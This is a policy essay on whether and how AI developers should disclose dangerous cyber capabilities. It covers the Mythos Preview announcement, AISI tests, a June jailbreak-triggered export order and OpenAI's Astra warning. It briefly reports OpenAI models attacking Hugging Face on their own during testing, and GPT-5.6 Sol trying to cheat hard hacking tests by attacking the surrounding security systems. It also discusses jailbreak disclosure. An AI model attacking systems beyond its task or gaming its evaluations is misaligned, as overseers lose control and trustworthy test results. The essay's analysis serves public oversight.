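In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues for publishing such information even though it may speed up rivals. He wrote the piece at the request of ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR. He wanted the group to share its test tasks, its results and its views on the strengths and weaknesses of AI agents, along with small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results.

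Christiano thinks ignorance of what models can do is dangerous in itself. A developer that underestimates its model may spend too little on protecting it from theft, or wrongly assume the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also react largely to what they believe models can do. He estimates that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

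He expects acceleration to do much less harm. The people pushing hardest for progress already work with the models, so it is mostly outsiders who learn from published results. Those people are also short of computing power and trained staff, which limits what extra enthusiasm can achieve. Some of the acceleration also comes at the expense of later progress, because an easy improvement made today is no longer available later.

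Christiano roughly estimates that speeding up progress on AI agents by one day now gives back about half a day later. He counts a later day as worth about twice as much, because researchers will then be studying systems closer to the dangerous ones. The gain (0.5 × 2) therefore equals the one-day loss. He is sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days instead of half a day, which would put the net result between a loss of one day and a gain of 0.8. For information about capabilities in general, his "wild guess" is that the benefits are five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

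This argument is weakest in its assumption about outsiders. They include regulators, but also the investors and governments that decide how much money a rival gets. Proof that a capability is possible is most likely to change the minds of people who were not already convinced. Christiano answers that information about capabilities matters more for policy than for investment. That may be true on average but not for an announcement that presents a model as a strategic weapon.

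The prospect of regaining lost time later is also less reassuring in 2026 than it was in 2023, because the period in which it could be regained shrinks as dangerous systems get closer. If days closer to the arrival of those systems are more valuable, as Christiano says, losing a day now does more harm than losing one in 2023.

### OpenAI and Aisle respond to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work, available only to vetted defenders. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a note with the same title, and the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, both described GPT-5.4-Cyber as OpenAI's response to Mythos.

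But OpenAI had launched the access programme in February and had already classified GPT-5.4 as High in cybersecurity. The new model was GPT-5.4 with extra training. The leak of Anthropic's draft blog post had also given OpenAI nearly three weeks' notice of Mythos, rather than one week. That was probably enough time to bring a launch forward, but not to build the programme or the underlying model.

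OpenAI's presentation of the release shows signs of commercial pressure. Anthropic had chosen about 50 organisations to receive Mythos. OpenAI instead promised access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and wrote, without naming Anthropic, that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, responded within two days by testing whether small, cheap models could find the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Stanislav Fort says in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company isolated the relevant code, added some context and asked each model to assess it. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder to find. One small model recovered the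 whole chain of reasoning, a second came close, and another assessed the code as robust.

A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw after the FreeBSD code had been repaired. Aisle ran six models three times each on the original and repaired code. All six found the real flaw every time, but only one correctly cleared the repaired code in all three runs, and three never did. A tool that flags repaired code would overwhelm programmers with false alarms. None of the models tested matched Mythos's solution to the hardest step of the FreeBSD attack, although several suggested alternatives that Aisle did not test.

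Critics objected that Aisle had made the task too easy. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no* notes that the models got detailed context and hints, including which parts of the code to examine. Fort acknowledges in his article that the tests do not show small models finding and exploiting such flaws on their own. In a discussion of that essay, he said Aisle should be judged by its full system, which has been finding unknown flaws in real software since mid-2025. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second report with similar findings. Neither report rules out that Mythos is better at building working attacks.

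The test shows how much a published example can narrow a rival's search. Aisle's models only had to recognise the flawed function that Mythos had to find among a great deal of code. But Aisle already knew before Anthropic's announcement that AI could find such flaws, because its own system had been finding them for months.

### Reactions in China

Chinese commentators mostly accepted Anthropic's claims. In *Claude Mythos*, ChinaTalk's collection of translated reactions, the consulting firm IDC warned that Chinese companies could neither use the model nor see the flaws it found in software that China's banks and power companies also run. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, worried that developers couldn't use the model for distillation. Developers often improve a weaker model this way, by training it on a stronger one's answers, but they can't do so with a model that nobody will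 sell them. Announcing a capability while withholding the model could therefore both motivate rivals and slow them down.

The most direct response came from the security company 360. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, unveiled a flaw-finding tool called Tulongfeng on June 24 and described it as "China's version of Mythos". Zhou argued that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". He admitted that Chinese models were 20–30% behind in basic ability but said 360 made up for this by combining them with security expertise, databases of flaws and automated tools. Shen's *Mutually assured disruption?* (2026) reports that Zhou also called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon".

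Despite the name, 360 had started before Mythos was public. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that the company had in recent months claimed to have found nearly 1,000 previously unknown flaws with an AI agent. By June it claimed 3,432, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, told Insurance Journal that the underlying ability was maturing even if 360 exaggerated. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that Microsoft credits other researchers with a Windows flaw that 360 claimed, which is one reason to doubt the company's claims.

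The Mythos announcement seems to have given Zhou a better argument for work he was already doing. He could also point to the US government's order that month that Anthropic stop exporting a less powerful version of the model, and he complained specifically that Chinese companies could not get comparable tools. Chinese officials were still concerned in September, when the country's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, cited Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

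| Response | Already under way | What the announcement may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber | The access programme and the underlying model | Launch date, scale and presentation |
| Aisle's test | A system for finding flaws, running since mid-2025 | Which flaws to test, and where to look |
| 360's Tulongfeng | AI tools that 360 credited with close to 1,000 flaws | The name, the publicity and perhaps the budget |

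### How much rivals on the same trend learn

An announcement may tell rivals little if they are already moving in the same direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* fits this view, calling the model a step up in a field that "was already rapidly improving". Ideas also tend to occur to several people at once. Christiano recalls that within two months of GPT-3's release, users had independently discovered several times that it helps to have a model write out its reasoning. Late in 2026, two laboratories separately found cryptographic weaknesses.

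Still, a company can know where a trend is heading without knowing when it will get there. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), a compilation of public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks but found the gain in discovering flaws unclear. A rival that expected this level of skill in November would have learned in April that it already existed.

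The news also gave rivals hints about how Anthropic had built the model. They learned that the skill had come from general training rather than from security exercises, and leaked documents described a model larger than Anthropic's previous best. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that Mythos fits the trend after accounting for its size and the time elapsed, but that being able to increase size again effectively breaks the trend. This would be more useful than a list of old bugs to a laboratory deciding whether to pay for a much larger model.

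A rival developer that learns nothing from an announcement may still change its plans, because its customers and government have learned something. The argument from a shared trend is therefore fairly convincing when it claims that an announcement adds little to what rival engineers know, but much less convincing when it claims that rivals' budgets and launch dates won't change.

### What would show that an announcement sped anyone up

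The obvious way to measure how much an announcement helps rivals is to see how quickly they catch up. In tests on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. This apparent acceleration is only weak evidence about the effect of the Mythos announcement. One of the open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched a closed model released five months earlier. That puts DeepSeek V4-Pro's release in about April, too soon for the announcement to have shaped its training. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index and finds a gap close to the low end of AISI's 2025 range.

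In July the British and American governments published a joint test of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). So its developer did not catch up rapidly in the first three months. Anthropic's chief executive had suggested that open-source and Chinese developers could match Mythos in six to twelve months, which is roughly the delay one would expect without any announcement.

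The gap is also an imperfect measure, because it stays the same if an announcement speeds up leaders and followers equally. A better test would compare each rival's progress in cybersecurity with its progress in a skill that had not made headlines. If the two had improved together until April 2026 and cybersecurity then improved faster, the announcement would be a plausible cause, but so would the export ban and growing demand for security tools.

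Dated internal records would be better evidence of whether the announcement sped up rival developers' work. If a company rejected a budget in February and approved it in May, giving Mythos as the reason, that would be strong evidence of acceleration. There would be strong evidence against acceleration if the company had carried out its February plan on schedule.

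## What a public announcement lets outsiders do: Mythos Preview and Astra

Customers, researchers, journalists and legislators can also use announcements to hold a developer to account. To do that, they have to learn of the finding, check whether it is true, compare the developer's conduct with its promises, and impose consequences if the conduct falls short.

Any of these steps can fail. Suppose the invented company whose model broke into building control systems announces the result and promises not to sell the model until it can block such attacks. Outsiders have learned something they could hardly have discovered themselves, but only because the company chose to tell them. If the company also has a worse finding and doesn't disclose it, outsiders won't know to ask about it.

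Researchers need access to the model to test the claim, and the company has a good reason to refuse. It can give a few of them access, but then it chooses the testers and may control what they publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe the same problem for jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for people who find jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons. Participants must sign agreements not to publish their findings without permission, and the companies grade those findings by criteria that participants can't see.

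Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise only if the promise is specific. If the company had promised to wait until an outside laboratory had spent 200 hours failing to break the safeguards, everyone could see whether it kept its word. If it promised only to wait until it believed the safeguards were adequate, outsiders would find it almost impossible to tell whether it had broken that promise.

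Only those with power over a company can penalize it, such as customers who can leave or a regulator that can fine it. They can also penalize the wrong company. If a regulator responds to an announcement by restricting the company that made it, a competitor that has kept quiet about an equally dangerous model gains an advantage.

### What Anthropic announced in April

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering. Besides the old OpenBSD flaw, Anthropic described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Mythos Preview had also combined several flaws in Linux,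 which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

The maintainers had already patched all of these. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, short codes that will let anyone check later that it has not changed the details. It also published a 244-page system card, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and the main thing it withheld was the model.

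Anthropic gave defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. It began with 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. After the free credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

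Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days, by July 6, on what it had learned and which flaws its partners had fixed. The deadline made this promise easy to check. Its promise about release was much vaguer. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted eventually to sell models of the same class once it had made progress on safeguards. It did not say how much progress would be enough, so when it released such a model to the public in June, nobody could show from the April wording that this was too early.

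### The British government's test

The most important independent check came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles and a simulated attack on a company's network. The model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The simulated attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

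Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, a small sample that is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But no earlier model had finished it. The bigger limitation is that the network had no defenders watching it and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

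A newer version did better in May, finishing the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also finished a simulated attack on industrial equipment in 3 of 10 attempts; the April version had never completed it. AISI had estimated in February that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI found Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded that pace, but could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

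Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote that AISI's analysis backs up Anthropic's claim that Mythos is exceptionally good at identifying flaws. This slightly overstates what AISI found. AISI confirmed a large advance in hacking ability, but it tested the model on practice systems, so its results can't show whether the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software. Better evidence will come as maintainers patch the flaws and Anthropic reveals what the hashes stand for.

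### Banks and governments respond

The announcement also reached organisations that Anthropic had not invited into the programme. Finance officials met with banks to discuss the model, and Gizmodo describes British officials and finance leaders scrambling to draw up an action plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US administration's response to Mythos, largely because attacks using it could threaten the global financial system, according to Fortune (2026). JPMorgan Chase was already a Glasswing partner, but a small regional bank outside the programme could respond to the announcement by installing updates faster and asking its software suppliers whether they had access to the model.

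Publicity also let people object to how Anthropic had shared the model. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that European allies questioned why a private American company was making decisions with such consequences for their security. The article also notes that some schools, hospitals and utilities can't afford strong defences or run old systems for which no patches exist. Knowing about the danger does little for them unless they also get money or help.

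According to a *New York Times* report cited by Gizmodo, the Trump administration moved away from its hands-off approach to AI after the announcement, and the existence of Mythos helped bring about an executive order on AI safety. The order, which Trump signed on June 2, set up a voluntary system for testing the most advanced models before release. But Anthropic had also been discussing Mythos with US officials in private, so some of this might have happened without a public announcement. Publicity probably mattered more to organisations that had no such contact with Anthropic.

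### False alarms and missing specialists

Ten days after the announcement, Schneier published an essay with David Lie. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". In particular, outsiders didn't know how often Mythos reported a flaw in sound code. Anthropic had said that its security contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198. That figure shows that the model judges severity well, but doesn't measure how many worthless reports people had to discard.

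The missing number, the share of reports that are correct, greatly affects how much work defenders have. Suppose a model finds 3,000 real flaws and an engineer needs two hours to check each report. If half the reports are correct, there are 6,000 to check, which takes 12,000 hours. If only one in 50 is correct, there are 150,000, which takes 300,000 hours. Anthropic could truthfully announce "thousands" of flaws in either case.

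False alarms matter less for judging how dangerous the model is, because an attacker can have it build an attack, test it on a copy of the target, and discard the failures automatically. Schneier and Lie mention that Mythos turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship produced two. A working attack is good evidence that the flaw is real, so this comparison supports the claim of danger even without a false-alarm rate.

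Their other criticism concerns software that Anthropic's partners don't make. Language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects, and are probably worse with medical devices, industrial controls and the systems of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the expertise the model lacks. Schneier and Lie therefore want Anthropic to give academic researchers and specialists in these fields structured access, so that they can look for flaws before attackers do.

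A reader named Steve replied that this would increase the risk of abuse, and asked what would happen when professors shared the model with their graduate students. The unauthorised access that came to light a few days later made his worry more credible. But Schneier and Lie also asked for independent audits and for a rule that companies publish overall performance figures. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from a figure such as a false-alarm rate, so there seems to be no safety reason to withhold it.

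### The charge of marketing

Several of Schneier's readers thought Anthropic was advertising. John Michael Thomas accepted that Mythos was an advance but called the claim that it was too dangerous to release "pure marketing hype", like OpenAI's claim about GPT-2. K.S. argued that if the model had really found so many critical flaws, there should have been a flood of patches.

Anthropic clearly stood to gain from the announcement, because it was going to charge for Mythos Preview and a list of decades-old flaws that everyone else had missed is very good advertising for a security product. But that doesn't make its claims false. K.S.'s argument about patches is also weak, because ten days is not long for maintainers to fix thousands of flaws, and coordinated disclosure keeps unfixed flaws private. AISI's results are much better evidence, and they show that the model was a real advance.

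A reader called lurker replied that scary announcements are bad for sales. Ray Dillinger wrote that even if Anthropic was describing its results optimistically, somebody would be doing all of it and more within a year. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports alarm among people who work in cybersecurity and had less reason than Anthropic to promote the model.

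Some of the exaggeration came from readers. Anthropic had claimed thousands of flaws in total, including some in every major operating system and browser. An anonymous commenter noticed that an article linked from the essay had changed this to thousands "across every major operating system and browser", and the essay used much the same words. Most people learn about a finding from such summaries, so they may hold a company to a claim it never made.

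### Why the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national without a licence, including foreigners on its own staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

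A report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, triggered the order. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Fortune reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that other companies' models worried him. An administration official gave Axios much the same explanation in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), and Anthropic later confirmed it in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

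Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company also said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. These accounts are partly compatible. Amodei thought the jailbreak was trivial, so he may well have refused to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

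Officials were already suspicious of Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that they had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation had access to Mythos. The White House said the organisation had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. heise online's *Anthropic*, citing *Wired*, identifies it as the South Korean company SK Telecom. Anthropic withdrew the access, and a source close to Anthropic said the threat hadn't been needed.

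Other explanations have less support. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. A rumour that Mythos had broken into classified National Security Agency systems went viral, but IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims as 200 Elite Firms Quietly* traces it to a senator's remark quoted out of context.

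Amazon's discovery turned out to be minor. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity, and that the government could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to do so.

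### Whether Anthropic's own claims contributed

In *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, Albergotti (2026) argues that Anthropic bears some responsibility for the order. The company had warned publicly in April that models like Mythos could have severe consequences, and had lobbied harder than anyone for the government to take such dangers seriously. "The government was listening," he writes. If the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive reports his remarks correctly, Sacks similarly argued that Anthropic had itself called Mythos a "cyber weapon" that needed regulation, so fixing its weaknesses was Anthropic's job.

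There is good reason to think that capability claims mattered. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed Mythos's level. Officials can't have learned this from Amazon's demonstration, because much weaker models could reproduce it. They must have already believed that Mythos was exceptional, and the demonstration worried them because they thought a jailbreak might expose the rest of its abilities.

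It is less clear that the claims had to be public. Officials had heard about Mythos from Anthropic directly, and the Commerce Department had an agreement to test the company's models before release. They could have formed the same belief even if Anthropic had told no one else. A public warning does make government inaction more embarrassing, but none of the reports shows that this influenced the decision.

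Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government did not publish the order, its reasons, or its legal basis, which encouraged speculation that it was singling Anthropic out. Outsiders could compare Anthropic's conduct with its public promises, but they had no comparable document for judging the government's conduct.

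The most plausible account is that Amazon's report triggered the order, and that Mythos's reputation and the earlier dispute over foreign access made officials more willing to act on the report. Anthropic did much to create that reputation, so other developers could conclude that it is safer to say less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage them from being open with the government. A legal expert quoted anonymously in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* thought the order put voluntary cooperation at risk.

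Barton-Cooper and Gleave also credit the pressure with a new channel through which anyone can report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a secrecy agreement. Researchers can warn other developers, and can publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's equivalent programme for biological and chemical weapons remained closed. Since those weapons are hardly less dangerous, Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the difference.

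Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would cover how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would have scored low on added capability. If the scale had existed in June, Anthropic and the government could have argued about a score rather than whether the problem was "serious".

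### Astra's release in September

Eight weeks after the June order against Anthropic, OpenAI publicly announced its own dangerous-capability finding. One case proves little, but the order evidently did not deter every developer from making such announcements.

On August 7, OpenAI published its warning that Astra might be Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It said it wanted to "be transparent with the public and the safety and security communities" about a possible shift in capabilities. It may also have wanted to announce the news before it leaked. In July, OpenAI models had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face on their own during testing (Fortune, 2026). After that, a leak about a still more capable model would have looked much worse than an announcement.

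The August 7 statement disclosed a finding but no test results. Outsiders could look up the threshold and read a list of new security measures. Under these measures, OpenAI would isolate its test environments, encrypt the model more strongly and pause any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing down a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

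OpenAI gave more detail on August 18. It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and much other work on Astra were still on hold.

The confirmation on September 1 came with the test results on unknown flaws and the hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI also reported that Astra's safeguards refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did.

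Readers can question numbers like these in a way they could not question the August statement. If 8.5% of jailbreak attempts get past the model's own refusals and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation shows how much depends on OpenAI's other safeguards, including further filters and account bans, for which the post gave no comparable figure. It does not estimate the actual danger, because it leaves out those safeguards and real attempts are not independent.

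OpenAI also announced on September 1 that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later, 27 days after its first warning. Outside experts therefore had almost no time to examine the evidence and object. On September 9, OpenAI revised the card to explain how the cheating test related to Astra's training, and added that finding no failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Anyone deciding whether to trust the result would have wanted to know this before the release.

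After Astra's release, the public could test the ordinary version, but not the abilities that had made it Critical. The published hacking results came from a version for approved defenders, and at first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI admitted that these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

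OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, on September 22. It had configured the tests wrongly, so the card had contained incorrect scores for almost three weeks. The same day, OpenAI added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests.

| Date | What outsiders learned | What they could check | What they had to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Astra might be Critical | The definition of Critical | That the tests justified the warning |
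| August 18 | OpenAI had paused some training | Whether later statements agreed with this one | That the pauses took place and covered the risky work |
| September 1 | Astra was Critical, with test results | Whether the results fitted the definition | The results, and that the safeguards were sufficient |
| September 3 | The system card | How the ordinary version behaved | The hacking abilities of the restricted version |
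| September 9 and 22 | OpenAI had revised the system card | Which passages and scores OpenAI listed as changed | That no other results needed correcting |

### Whether the framework constrained OpenAI

OpenAI did slow Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the slowdown as required by the framework. That is true of the pause on work that did not meet the stricter rules and of the extra monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing needed for whatever OpenAI monitors.

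But the framework was probably not the reason for the most visible pause. OpenAI's September post said it had stopped some training for two weeks because of the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. It presumably would have done so even if Astra had been a weaker model. OpenAI also wrote in August that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, which suggests that the existing rules had not covered everything that went wrong. It restarted the large training run on August 28, before it had publicly confirmed that Astra was Critical.

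The framework also leaves OpenAI to decide the most important question, whether its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had added safeguards, but they had no agreed level of protection to compare them with. It would have been very hard to show that a release on September 3 broke the rules, or that one on August 20 would have. The August 7 announcement may have constrained OpenAI more than the framework did, because OpenAI could hardly release Astra afterwards without explaining whether the warning still applied.

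The delays are still the best evidence that OpenAI's internal standards can hold it back. In August, it wrote that meeting its new security standards had been very costly and had delayed its research, and it kept its largest training run on hold until stricter requirements were in place. But outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the cost, and OpenAI didn't say in either post what alignment results a model must achieve before such a run can go ahead. If it published that requirement along with each model's scores, outsiders could see whether a later model had met it.

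## How confidential reporting to governments works and what scrutiny it removes

A developer that fears helping attackers can report a finding only to government officials. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told US officials about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could weaken encryption, in talks that began in the summer of 2026. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects the government's classified systems, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. The public heard of it only in December, through an NSA warning that Schneier (2026) quotes in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

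### How a report would travel

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* gives the fullest design for a confidential channel, drawing on interviews with 66 experts. Suppose the US government had adopted this design, and the fictional company whose model broke into building control systems had discovered this capability halfway through training.

The company would send a standard form to a coordinating office in the government. The form would list the dangerous capabilities it had tested for, the results, who took part, how much computing power the model had needed, and what the company was doing to contain the danger. The company would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, because a thief could use them to build a competing model. It would face penalties for failing to report or reporting inaccurately.

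The office would have 15 employees and a budget of about $8 million, and would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. At the upper end, that is more than one report per employee per week, and some reports from the public would be weak. The proposal therefore calls for agreed categories of severity, like those US officials use to decide whether to watch a software flaw or act on it at once. Without them, one company might call a capability "high" if it could cause ten deaths, and another only if it could cause a thousand.

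The office would pass the report to a working group of agencies, companies and outside experts. CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure, would lead the group if the report concerned a cyber capability, and would check the result with the government's own testers. If the capability threatened hundreds or thousands of lives, the President and the National Security Council would take charge.

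Officials could then order tests of similar models to learn whether the ability was widespread. They could also warn allied governments, restrict exports, or make the company guard its model better against theft. In the proposal's cyber example, agencies use the model to find and repair flaws across several industries, and when an adversary attacks with a similar model a year later, it achieves very little.

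The public has no part in this sequence, and the proposal doesn't assign anyone to inform it or set a date for doing so. Trade secrets would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the proposal lists private working-group meetings as one advantage of putting the office in the Department of Homeland Security. If CISA received the report and didn't act on it, citizens would have no way to connect later attacks with the warning.

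Congress has not created such an office. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report some test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Federal reporting now depends mostly on companies' agreements with CAISI and on the voluntary testing system that Trump set up in June 2026. Companies largely decide what to report, and sometimes to whom. For example, Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the White House during a phone call about something else.

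### Rules in California, New York and the European Union

Some states have made reporting compulsory. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. A system card can serve as the summary. The law counts a developer as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year and it has trained, or plans to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations.

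California requires companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from their internal use of their own models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but amendments replaced publication with the confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This is a large concession, because a company's most capable model is often one that it has not released.

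The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027 and copies most of these rules. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any change in the three-month schedule.

The European Union gives officials much more information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most capable models, their whole safety framework and a full report on each model, normally by the time they release it. They may black out passages only where national security law requires it. The public gets summaries, and only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce the risk.

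| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
| What only officials get | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | The same | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
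| Whom officials may tell | For incidents, the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Other government bodies, about both incidents and internal use | Other EU authorities, and foreign ones that sign a confidentiality agreement |
| What officials must publish | Yearly anonymous totals of incidents, from 2027 | The same, from 2028 | The Code sets no such duty |

Both states exempt the confidential reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist can't use those laws to get them. Both also let developers redact the documents they publish if they describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

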